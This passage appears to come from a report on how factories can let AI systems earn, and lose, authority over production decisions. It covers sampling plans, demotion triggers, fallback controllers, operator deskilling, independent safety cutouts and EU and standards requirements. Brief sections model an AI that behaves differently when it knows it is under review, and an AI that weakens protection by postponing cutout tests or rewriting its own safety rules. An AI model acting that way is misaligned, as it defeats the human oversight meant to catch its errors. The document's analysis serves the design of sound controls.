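| 10% | 99.98% | 0.002% |

The last column rises and then falls. An AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time almost never produces 100 sound proposals in a row, so it stays under full review and engineers catch its faults. The worst case is an AI with a fault rate of about 2.1 percent, which can reach sampling and still do some damage there. Even then, only 1.1 percent of proposals pass with a fault. This limit holds even if the company doesn't know the AI's fault rate.

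A run of 100 sound proposals would be weak evidence as a one-time test, since an AI with a 2 percent fault rate has a 13 percent chance of passing on its first attempt. This weakness is acceptable in Dodge's plan because sampling continues afterward and a single detected fault cancels the pass.

Deming's all-or-nothing rule works when the fault rate is known and steady, but Dodge's plan is more useful for an AI whose fault rate could change.

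The company can adjust *i* and *f* to suit the decision class. In the earlier example of recipe changes for familiar boards, the threshold was 0.4 percent. To keep the average below that threshold with a 10 percent sample, engineers would need to see about 275 sound recipes in a row before they switch to sampling. At 1,000 recipes a year, this would take more than three months even if the AI made no mistakes.

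The formulas describe long-run averages. Mayureesawan simulated production runs of different lengths and found that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of about 2,000 items or more. A factory with 1,000 recipe changes a year would need two years to reach that number. In the first months, engineers should expect to review more than the formula predicts, because the plan starts with full review.

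### If reviewers miss faults or faults come in bursts

Dodge's calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the proposals they review. If they catch only 70 percent, they see longer runs of apparently sound proposals, so sampling starts sooner and the share reviewed at a 2 percent fault rate drops from 46 to 31 percent. The share of proposals that pass with a fault rises from 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

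The effect is much greater with a poor AI. At a 10 percent fault rate, engineers still review over 99 percent of proposals, but they miss enough faults that 3 percent of all proposals pass with one. The 1.1 percent limit therefore no longer holds. Before it relies on the plan, a company needs to measure what share of faults its engineers catch, for example by planting errors.

The calculation also assumes statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a fault, with each item's result independent of the others. AI faults could easily violate both conditions. A drifting sensor can spoil every proposal for an afternoon, and an unfamiliar product can suddenly raise the fault rate.

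Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, although a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as

(1 − f) ÷ (1 + i × f)

which is 8.2 percent for the plan above. The worst case is easy to reconstruct. The AI makes 100 sound proposals under full review, and every proposal is faulty as soon as sampling begins. On average, nine faulty ones pass before engineers happen to review the tenth and go back to full review. That makes 9 faults in every 110 proposals.

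This scenario is more plausible for an AI that has learned to behave differently under review than for a production line. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider it hardly realistic there, since it would take an "evil demon" who always knows which phase the inspector is in. The company should therefore keep the review phase out of the AI's inputs and choose the sample only after the AI has finalised its proposals.

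### More levels, and rules for moving between them

A plan can have more than two levels of review. In a 1955 version, engineers might review every proposal, then half, then a quarter, then an eighth, moving down a level each time they find *i* sound proposals in a row. If they find a fault, they go back one level. In a stricter 1957 version, they return to full review from any level.

If *i* is 100 and there is no lowest level, the version that goes back one level lets through faults in at most about 1.1 percent of proposals, while the version that goes back to full review does so in at most 0.7 percent. Both figures assume perfect reviewers and a steady fault rate. The stricter version requires more review but responds faster if the AI suddenly gets much worse.

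Many factories already use switching rules of this kind for deliveries. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the current edition of ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting products in batches. Inspectors take a sample from each batch and accept or refuse the whole batch on the result. They start with normal inspection and switch to a stricter or lighter form as results come in. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the rules, without stating which edition it follows:

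| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 out of 5 or fewer consecutive batches refused | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches accepted | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 batches refused | Stop accepting on the basis of samples |
| Normal | Switching score of at least 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | 1 batch refused | Normal inspection |

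The switching score builds up over a series of good batches. ISO (2011), an amendment to the previous edition, also let 10 accepted batches in a row replace the score if the responsible authority approved.

Under the 2026 standard, inspection tightens automatically when quality deteriorates, to protect the customer, but the responsible authority decides whether to grant lighter inspection as an incentive. A factory should likewise reduce an AI's authority automatically after a bad record, and treat a good record only as grounds for considering an increase.

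The standard also applies separately to each production process, even if two processes make the same product. Counting each decision class separately would follow the same principle.

### Noticing that the AI has become worse

Dodge's plan requires a response to every fault found. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, a company may prefer to accept a small, steady number of faults and respond only when the number rises. It can use a control chart, which plots the number of faults over time and marks a limit that the number would rarely exceed by chance.

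Suppose an AI makes 1,000 setpoint changes a week and engineers review a random 50. The AI normally gets 2 percent wrong, so they find one fault a week on average. If four or more faults in a week trigger an alarm, an unchanged AI will cause a false alarm about once every 56 weeks. If the fault rate triples to 6 percent, the alarm will come after 2.8 weeks on average. Raising the threshold to five would reduce false alarms to one every six years, but the average wait to detect the tripled fault rate would double to 5.6 weeks.

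A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, also takes account of smaller rises that last for several weeks. Hryniewicz describes a procedure by Beattie from 1962 that adds each new count to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, *k*:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + faults found − k)

With an allowance of two and an alarm at a total of three, five weeks could look like this:

| Week | Faults found | Running total |
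|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 (alarm) |

No single week reached four faults, so the simple chart would not have raised an alarm. On average, this CUSUM detects a tripled fault rate in 3.4 weeks and gives a false alarm about once in three years.

That is still slow, because nearly 200 wrong setpoint changes would take effect in 3.4 weeks at a 6 percent fault rate. A control chart therefore suits changes where each fault does little damage, but a class of changes that can ruin a batch needs a larger sample or an immediate response to a single fault.

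A company can get an earlier warning by watching the AI's inputs. Gu and colleagues describe, for example, how Liveline's software runs statistical tests that compare incoming sensor data with the models' training data. If a new batch of polymer produces unfamiliar readings, the software can detect the change before anyone counts a bad part. Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to bad decisions, so a sensible first response is to review more of the AI's decisions.

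### When should the AI lose authority?

Two of the roadmaps described earlier include specific triggers. In the office framework by Bara, the AI moves down a tier immediately in three cases:

- A reviewer finds a critical error.
- The error rate exceeds the limit for two work cycles in a row.
- The team no longer has the capacity to check the AI's work.

Any team member can start the demotion without formal approval. On a factory floor, this would include the oven operator, who may notice smoke before the process engineer sees a problem on the chart. The two-cycle rule is too slow for production, because two-week cycles would leave a failing AI in charge for a month. A factory should define the rule in decisions or hours.

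Weber and Taneja make demotion automatic. An agent loses a tier on a skill if its correction rate exceeds a set limit, or if an unfamiliar case raises its uncertainty above another limit. To regain the tier, it must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new human authorisation. Weber and Taneja don't give values for either limit, and their pilot didn't test demotion.

#### Why withdrawal should be faster than promotion

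Withdrawing authority a day late can cost far more than granting it a day late. Suppose an AI writes 20 soldering recipes a day, with the same figures as in the earlier example: 50 dollars for a review, 10,000 dollars for a wrong recipe, and reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors. Reviewing every recipe costs 1,000 dollars a day, so the company loses at most that much by promoting a good AI a day late. If the AI's error rate rises to 5 percent, it writes an average of one wrong recipe a day, and review would save an average of 7,000 dollars. After subtracting the 1,000 dollars for review, each day's delay in withdrawing authority costs the company 6,000 dollars.

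Engineers also need more evidence to widen the AI's authority than to withdraw it. They need about 300 faultless decisions to rule out an error rate above 1 percent, but one recipe for the wrong alloy can reveal a serious problem.

A company must prepare for the extra review work that comes with withdrawing an AI's authority. If engineers review 20 of the AI's 200 decisions a day and it loses its authority, they have all 200 to review. A company that reduced its staff after giving the AI more authority can't review them all, and rushed reviewers would miss more faults. It needs people it can call on, a way to slow the AI down, or a fallback controller that can handle the decisions they can't get to.

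#### How to avoid constant switching

An AI whose fault rate is near the threshold can gain and lose authority repeatedly by chance. Suppose the limit is a 2 percent fault rate and the company checks the rate after every 50 reviewed decisions. An AI with a steady fault rate of exactly 2 percent would exceed the limit and lose its authority at about 26 percent of checks.

Separate thresholds for withdrawing and restoring authority reduce this problem. The company might withdraw authority when the fault rate is clearly above 3 percent, and restore it only when the rate is below 1 percent over several hundred decisions. Between the two thresholds, the AI keeps its current level of authority.

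Another solution is to tolerate an isolated fault. Dodge and a colleague proposed this in 1951 because the original plan switched too often. In their version, engineers keep sampling after one fault and return to full review only if they find a second among the next *k* proposals in the sample. With *i* and *k* both 100 and a 10 percent sample, the results are:

| AI's fault rate | Proposals per cycle, original plan | Proposals per cycle, tolerant plan | Passed with a fault, original | Passed with a fault, tolerant |
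|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,130 | 7,203 | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| 2% | 827 | 1,404 | 1.09% | 1.38% |

With the exception, full review returns less than a third as often for a good AI, and hardly any more faults get through. The increase in faults is larger for a mediocre AI. The exception should never cover dangerous faults, because a single one is reason enough to withdraw authority.

A smaller response may be enough. In Bara's invented example, a software team discovers a faulty test that its sample had missed. The team raises the sampling rate from 15 to 25 percent but leaves the AI at the same tier, because a later check had caught the error. Engineers may hesitate to act if their only option is to switch off the AI, so a factory could define several such responses in advance.

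### What must the AI earn again after an update?

For continuous sampling, the US military's acceptance standard *MIL-STD-1916* allows inspectors to sample only while all units have the same configuration and production conditions are stable. If either changes, or if production stops for more than three operating days, they return to inspecting every unit, even if they have found no faults.

A new model version is a change of configuration, so this rule would put the AI back under full review after every update. Whether that is practical depends on how often updates arrive and how many decisions the AI makes. Liveline retrains a controller about every four weeks. An AI that writes 1,000 recipes a year produces about 77 in that time, so it could not reach 100 sound recipes in a row before the next update. An AI that makes 1,000 setpoint changes a day could reach 100 in under three hours, but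 the review would then cover only the operating conditions of those few hours.

A company with slow decision classes therefore has to update its AI less often, accept permanent review, or find other evidence. Comparing the old and new versions on stored cases, as in Liveline's backtests, shortens the review but doesn't replace it, because the stored cases don't include future products.

Not every change calls for a complete restart. A reasonable policy would link the new evidence to what changed:

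| Change | Evidence to earn again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Tests on stored cases, then full review of every class the model decides |
| New product or material | Full review of decisions about that product or material |
| Replaced sensor or heater | Full review of decisions that depend on it |
| Return to an earlier version | A short check, if the products and equipment are still the same |

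The last row is a good reason to keep the previous version ready to run. That version already has a track record, and the company can restore it in minutes while engineers find out what is wrong with the new one.

### How does control return to people?

Suppose an AI runs the soldering oven alone and lowers the peak temperature in small steps during a night shift. Each step is within its limit, but together they leave the solder too cool.

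1. **Detection.** A monitor that is independent of the AI compares the current recipe with the last one an engineer approved. It trips when the difference reaches 8 °C.
2. **Fallback.** Software blocks the AI's commands and loads the approved recipe, which the PLC then carries out. The line stops feeding new boards until the temperature is right. At three boards a minute, about 15 are still in the oven, and operators set these aside.
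3. **Alert.** The engineer on duty receives one message that explains what tripped the monitor, what the fallback controller is doing and what needs a decision. Forty separate alarms would hide this.
4. **Diagnosis.** The engineer finds out why the AI kept lowering the temperature and which earlier boards it affected.
5. **Restart.** A named person decides whether the AI may resume. It starts again under full review, with a new count of sound proposals.

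The AI shouldn't be responsible for detection, because whatever causes it to make an error could also cause its own check to fail. The over-temperature cutout remains separate from all five steps, but it would do nothing here because it protects against too much heat, not too little.

Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of falling scores, each with a different remedy. If the agent has got worse, the company should restore an earlier version and review more of its work. If the professional's own method has changed, the agent needs new examples. If the standard of judgement has shifted, the company needs a new definition and a new baseline. A factory should add a fourth cause, a change in the equipment or a faulty sensor, because retraining the AI on false readings would make matters worse.

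The engineer also has to decide how far back to look. When inspectors find a critical fault during sampling, *MIL-STD-1916* requires them to inspect everything since the last good unit. For an engineer who samples 10 percent of decisions, that means reviewing about nine unreviewed decisions on average. In the oven example, the temperature drifted for hours, so the engineer should go back to the first step down.

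A good fallback controller, such as Liveline's PID controller, lets the line keep running while somebody investigates. Without one, the engineer would have to take over a faulty process immediately, before understanding the fault.

But a fallback can become outdated. The approved recipes cover only the boards that engineers wrote them for. If the AI has handled all new products alone for two years, there may be no approved recipe for most of what the factory now makes, and the company would have to stop the line if it withdrew the AI's authority. To keep the fallback useful, engineers need to approve and test a basic recipe for each new product, even if the AI's own version performs better.

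The problem is worse for an AI that designs production lines, because engineers can restore the previous version of a control script but not a production line that robots have dismantled.

### Can engineers still take over?

Returning control to engineers assumes that they can still do the job. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this assumption with a navigation task. People made decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, an early kind of decision software, which then failed. They lost more of their understanding of the situation under heavier automation than when they had kept more control, and this loss was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

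*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. The disadvantages were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In a factory, that happens when an AI goes from displaying a temperature trend to choosing the setpoint.

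Most of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, where people lose track of a situation within a session. A case from medicine suggests that skill can also decline over months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after.

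The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Finding a growth on a moving image is quite different from writing a soldering recipe. Still, the doctors were experienced and kept doing examinations without the AI, so it is risky to assume that an engineer's skill will last for years without use.

#### What practice can preserve

Bara proposes regular work cycles in which people do a task without AI. This keeps them in practice and shows how well they can still do it. In a factory, engineers might write every recipe themselves for one week in ten. If five engineers used to write 1,000 recipes a year, each would go from writing 200 a year to about 20. Bara doesn't recommend a frequency, and nobody has shown whether 20 is enough to keep an engineer in practice.

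Practice should preserve some abilities better than others:

- **Procedures** are the easiest to practise. Engineers can rehearse how to block the AI's commands, load an approved recipe and set boards aside until they can do it quickly.
- **Ordinary judgement** needs real work. Engineers have to write recipes for current products and see how the boards turn out, since an exercise with last year's products won't teach them about this year's components.
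- **Diagnosis of rare faults** is difficult to maintain. A simulator can reproduce past failures, but engineers who know that a drill is coming are already alert, and nobody can rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined.
- **Awareness of the current situation** isn't a skill that a drill can store. An engineer who practised last month still won't know what the AI has changed since midnight.

Engineers need regular contact with the line to stay aware of how it is running. The random sample in Dodge's plan helps a little because it regularly shows them current decisions. A short handover at the start of each shift could cover the AI's recent changes, the reasons for them and any unusual readings.

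Bara warns that companies under pressure may drop such measures first. One way to prevent this is to make the AI's continued authority depend on them. For example, the company could interrupt the AI without notice twice a year, with the safety functions active and spare boards on the line, and measure how long engineers take to restore good production. If they take too long, the AI should go back to a level where engineers make more of the decisions, even if its own record is perfect.

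## Which decisions should stay outside the gates?

A company should never let an AI earn the authority to switch off, weaken or redesign the devices that protect people from the AI's mistakes. A good record shows that the AI seldom makes dangerous decisions, but the devices are there for when it does. People should also keep the authority to restart equipment after a safety device has stopped it, and to change the conditions the AI must meet to gain more authority. None of the laws, standards and official guidance discussed below contains an approval rate or accident-free period that would qualify an AI for any of these powers.

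### How an independent safety function works

The soldering oven's over-temperature cutout is a safety function. In normal operation, the PLC reads a temperature sensor and switches the heaters through a relay. The cutout has its own parts:

1. A second sensor measures the temperature in the same zone.
2. A trip relay, a simple device with one fixed limit, compares the reading with, say, 320 °C. It has no network connection, so the AI can't change the limit.
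3. Above the limit, the trip relay opens a heavy-duty switch in the heaters' power supply.
4. The heaters stay off until a person has found the cause and pressed a reset button on the oven.

The PLC would keep heating if the AI requested 400 °C, if the PLC's sensor came loose and read far too low, or if the PLC's relay jammed in the "on" position. The cutout would still stop the heaters, because it doesn't use any of the faulty parts. Its switch needs power to stay closed, so a cut wire in the trip circuit also turns the heaters off. The conveyor keeps running, since stopping it would leave boards in the heat.

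### Why a better record can't replace the cutout

A cutout can also fail unnoticed, because it does nothing until the oven overheats. Technicians test it by simulating an excessive temperature. Suppose a hidden fault develops once in 50 years on average, and technicians test the cutout every year. A fault then lasts six months on average before a test reveals it, so the cutout is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1 percent of the time. If the AI overheats the oven once every two years, badly enough to start a fire unless the cutout works, the company can expect a fire once in 200 years.

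| AI overheats the oven dangerously | Cutout | Expected fires |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | Tested every year | One in 200 years |
| Once in 2 years | Tested every 5 years | One in 40 years |
| Once in 20 years | None | One in 20 years |

An AI that is ten times safer but has no cutout would cause ten times as many fires. It would have to be 100 times safer to make up for the missing cutout. To show that level of safety from operation alone, the company would need to run one oven for about 600 years without dangerous overheating.

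The second row shows how an AI could weaken the cutout without changing it. If the AI schedules maintenance and postpones the test to reduce downtime, fires become five times as likely, but the production figures look slightly better. The ISM article described earlier treats routine maintenance scheduling as a low-risk task that an agent may do alone, but tests of safety functions should be an exception.

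A record also can't show what the AI would do under attack. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It warns that someone could manipulate an AI's data, model or software to bypass safety measures. Wei likewise describes how a cyberattack could alter the AI's decisions and lead to an accident. Years of good decisions would not prevent this, but an attacker can't remotely reach a trip relay that has no network connection.

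### What separation do the safety standards require?

IEC 61511 is the counterpart of IEC 61508 for process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. It distinguishes the control system, which runs production, from the safety system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. Engineers must keep the two separate enough that a fault in the control system can't disable the safety system. The systems may share a part only if an analysis shows that the protection remains reliable enough.

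Under IEC 61508, a company can instead treat the production controller as a safety system and develop it to the same strict requirements. This would be very hard for a large learned model, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify in advance. The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. For most factories, it is more practical to keep the controller separate from the safety system.

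The standards also limit the reliability a company can claim from a production controller's good record. Unless the company develops the controller as a safety system, it can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), no matter how long that record is.

IEC 61511 doesn't cover soldering ovens. Machine builders use related standards such as ISO 13849, but a separate cutout serves the same purpose.

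### Is Wei's rule layer independent enough?

Wei proposes a "hard constraint layer", a set of rules that software applies to every proposal from the AI. Each rule specifies what triggers it, what kind of limit it imposes, what it applies to and its priority. Safety comes first, followed by quality, efficiency and cost. In his example, the temperature controller of a soldering oven may not heat a zone further if the measured temperature there exceeds the safety limit. The AI can't override this rule to save time or energy, and the rules stay in place when the company improves the model.

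This rule is a good defence against bad proposals, but it can't replace the cutout. Wei doesn't specify a separate sensor or a separate way to cut the power. If the oven's only sensor reads 80 °C too low, the rule won't trigger in time. If the heater relay has jammed, an instruction to stop heating has no effect. Wei does say a factory needs a physical safety layer and calls the rules its digital expression, so he probably intends a factory to have both.

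It is less clear who may edit the rules. Wei defines his factory as one where the AI governs its own objectives, rules, boundaries and risks. If those rules include the safety rules, an AI that can't override a limit could still rewrite it. A company can prevent this by giving the AI read-only access to them and having a named engineer approve every change.

The universal line creates another problem because the AI designs the factory's machines. If it designs both the next oven and its cutout, one misunderstanding about the maximum temperature could end up in both. Wei wants external assessors to check self-made equipment periodically. An assessor should check any safety function before anyone switches the machine on, working from the hazard rather than the AI's design.

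#### Who decides on a safety shutdown?

Wei calls for human review of safety shutdowns, which is hard to reconcile with the "red shutdown" in his risk controls. The AI layer triggers that shutdown, and he doesn't mention a reviewer. These may be different kinds of shutdown, but he doesn't explain the difference.

A protective trip can't wait for a reviewer's approval. Suppose a heater jams on, the zone warms by 1 °C per second, and a fire becomes likely 50 °C above the limit. The cutout must then shut off the heater within 50 seconds of the zone passing the limit. If a reviewer takes five minutes to notice the alert, read it and agree, the decision comes more than four minutes too late.

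The cutout should therefore act without anyone's consent, and a person should decide when to restart. Review before a shutdown makes sense when the shutdown isn't urgent, for example if the AI recommends stopping the line tomorrow because a fan is wearing out. In some processes an abrupt stop is dangerous, so engineers should work out a safe shutdown sequence for them when they design the plant, not during the emergency.

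#### What does "full authority" include?

Wei's stage 4 gives the AI full authority over production, but he also wants people to keep ultimate control and review major decisions. These positions are compatible if "full authority" covers all production decisions but not safety. However, he never lists what is excluded.

Zheng and colleagues are clearer about this, since their scheme has people set the operating boundaries even at the highest of its five permission levels. They expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three. A company that follows Wei's roadmap could list its exclusions before stage 1, while it still has engineers who know why each limit exists.

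### What do the law and official guidance require?

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

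Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but they don't generally have to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An AI that adjusts an oven without approval could therefore comply if operators understood it and could stop it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

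The EU AI Omnibus negotiations nearly failed over the treatment of industrial AI. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt AI in machinery and other regulated products from the Act because these products already had their own safety laws. The final text partly exempts machinery. Article 14, on human oversight, no longer applies to it directly, but the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission drafts them, nobody knows exactly what oversight a machine with high-risk AI will need.

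Many factory AIs may not count as high-risk. The amended Act applies to AI that serves as a safety component, and its preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation. But the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. An oven AI could arguably meet that definition if the oven has no independent cutout, and a reliable cutout would strengthen the case that it doesn't.

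#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. It treats AI differently depending on whether the AI performs a safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine.

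A manufacturer can't certify such a system alone if it uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve by itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists it among six categories that need a third-party assessment. Machines with such a system built in also need one, unless the system has been sold separately. The regulation has no accuracy threshold or trial period that would remove this requirement.

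The regulation's safety requirements also nearly prohibit letting AI set safety limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function during its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

These rules could greatly affect Wei's universal line, because they also apply to machines that a company builds for its own use. In the EU, a factory would need to show that each of these machines complies before putting it into service.

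#### The international robot standard

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in its first part and the installation around it in its second. Its many numerical limits are limits on physical risks. For example, when a person controls a robot manually at reduced speed, the robot's tool may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The person also holds an enabling switch, and the robot stops if they let go.

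The standard requires protective functions such as emergency stops to work whatever program the robot is running. An AI could therefore program the robot's movements, but it shouldn't be able to change the speed limits, restricted zones or stop functions that protect people. Many robot controllers already keep these settings separate and protect them with a password. When someone walks into a fenced cell and stops the robot, a person outside the cell has to reset it before it can move again.

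#### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is the most direct on delegation. It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is stricter than the arrangements at Google's data centres or the JSR chemical plant.

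It tells operators to set thresholds at which they return to non-AI systems, but lets them choose the values. Its one worked example, an invented project to predict generator failures, has targets such as 25 percent less downtime. These targets help the operator judge whether the project is worthwhile, not whether to give the AI more authority.

| Rule or guidance | Numerical gate for more authority? | Role for people | Delegation it rules out |
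|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk AI | Operation that people can't oversee or interrupt |
| Machinery Regulation | No | Third party assesses self-evolving safety components | Changes to safety settings that could create a hazard |
| ISO 10218:2025 | No, but it has physical limits | Manual control, and reset after entry to a fenced cell | None by name, but protective functions must work whatever the program |
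| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | No, but they cap the credit for a good record | Engineers design and assess the safety system | Reliance on an ordinary controller for safety |
| CISA guidance | No, operators set their own fallback thresholds | Human in the loop for most active control | Safety decisions by language models (advice only) |

### When does human approval make things worse?

Wei argues that human participation becomes a bottleneck once a factory is too complex for people to follow. CISA warns that an AI that directly controls equipment can cause trouble before operators notice, and that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

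A legal duty to supervise doesn't solve this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause over-reliance, which the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address. It also questions how authorities could enforce a duty to make people aware of their own bias. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. These concerns are consistent with the evidence on careless approvals.

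Suppose an AI checks the oven for danger every minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks. That is about ten false alarms a week, or 525 a year. If real danger occurs once a year, only about one in 526 of the alarms an operator has to confirm will be real. After a few months, the operator may dismiss them all out of habit.

Letting the AI stop the oven by itself would avoid the delay, but ten false stops a week would be expensive. The company could set a gate that lets the AI stop the oven without consent once its false alarms are rare enough, because a false stop loses production but hurts nobody if the shutdown is safe. The company should not set any gate that lets the AI prevent a stop.

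The case against mandatory approval is therefore strong for urgent protective actions and frequent decisions that do little damage, but weak for decisions that remove protection, because these are rare and waiting usually loses only production time.

| Decision | Should a person have to consent first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting heater power at the safety limit | No | Delay increases the danger |
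| Adjusting heater power within limits | No | It happens several times a second |
| Withdrawing the AI's authority | No | Delay lets more errors through |
| Sequencing non-urgent orders | Not after the AI has passed its gate | Mistakes are cheap |
| Restarting after a safety trip | Always | Someone has to find the cause |
| Changing or bypassing a safety limit, or postponing its test | Always | It weakens the protection against the AI's own errors |
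| Changing the AI's gates or the records behind them | Always | The AI would be judging itself |

For the last three decisions, a signature alone is weak protection because people can approve a dangerous change as carelessly as a routine one. Suppose an engineer has to bypass the unloading robot's light curtain to clear a jam. The company could require a second person's agreement, limit the robot to its manual speed and have the bypass expire after 15 minutes. These precautions would be unworkable for 1,000 setpoint changes a day, but they are practical here because a factory needs such a bypass only occasionally.

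## Are numerical gates better than expert judgement?

A numerical gate is better than expert judgement at stopping a promotion that a company wants for the wrong reasons, but worse at showing that a promotion is safe. The two therefore work best together. The AI must pass the gate before anyone may promote it, and a named person can still refuse the promotion.

### The case for choosing a threshold in advance

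Suppose a plant manager has to decide in December whether the AI may change soldering recipes without approval. Two engineers have left, a large order is due in January, and the remaining engineers spend 20 hours a week on reviews. The AI has a mixed record that the manager would have called inadequate in June but now finds good enough, and the manager may not notice that the standard has changed.

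The argument for a gate has three premises:

1. The pressure to stop reviewing depends on staffing and deadlines, not on how good the AI is.
2. People under this pressure tend to interpret a mixed record favourably.
3. A threshold doesn't move with the pressure if the company chose it earlier and the people under pressure can't change it.

If all three are true, the company should choose the threshold before it knows how the AI will score.

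A fixed threshold has other advantages too. An auditor can check whether the AI reached it without having to assess the manager's judgement. Two plants with the same AI and the same products get the same answer, even if one manager is an optimist. (Plants where errors cost different amounts should share the method for setting the threshold, not the number.)

Numerical gates also make demotion less personal. An engineer who withdraws the AI's authority because its fault rate went above 3 percent doesn't have to accuse a colleague of promoting it too early. In his August paper, Wei says companies should use the same kinds of evidence for promotion and demotion, and publish the reasons for a demotion. A manager who relied on audit results to promote the AI would then find it hard to dismiss them when they get worse.

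The third premise is the weakest, because the gate offers no protection if the manager can lower the threshold from 85 to 80 percent in December.

### How a standard slipped before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. Engineers had seen heat damage to O-rings on earlier flights.

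In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA came to accept this damage. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they began to look normal. Each decision to fly became a precedent for the next, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the decision had been right. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

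The second O-ring in each joint contained the gas on these flights. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping the programme to redesign the joint. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, Feynman (1986) likewise found that NASA's pre-flight review criteria often became gradually less strict.

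This history supports the first two premises. NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule mattered most when the evidence was ambiguous. It could affect decisions without anyone being reckless, and Vaughan stresses that each decision made sense to the people who made it.

Extra layers of expert review didn't solve the problem. NASA had a four-level review before each flight, open to everyone and meant to be adversarial. But the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their analysis, so they confirmed the groups' conclusions. A factory has the same weakness if the team that runs the AI also prepares the only report on its performance.

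#### Would a gate have stopped the launch?

Before the Challenger launch, the company that made the boosters advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 °F (about 12 °C). The company's managers then reversed this advice, although its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continuing objections. It concluded that they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

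Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the engineers also lacked the data to persuade managers that a cold launch was unsafe. If NASA had set a temperature limit months earlier, anyone who wanted to launch in the cold would have needed data to show that it was safe, and they had none. This is the best argument for a gate in the case, but it assumes that NASA would have kept to the limit, and NASA had already waived other O-ring requirements.

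The choice of indicator also mattered. NASA declared the shuttle operational after only four flights, and completed 24 flights without losing a shuttle before the Challenger accident. Feynman reports that working engineers put the risk of losing one at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. The programme would therefore have passed a gate that counted accidents but failed one that allowed no O-ring damage.

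NASA tried to make its safety staff more independent after the accident, but their funding still came from the activities they oversaw. Vaughan describes how budget cuts later reduced the safety staff and how a series of successful missions made the cuts seem reasonable. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after coming to accept another recurring problem, foam breaking off the fuel tank. The person responsible for upholding a factory's threshold should therefore not depend on the plant manager for funding.

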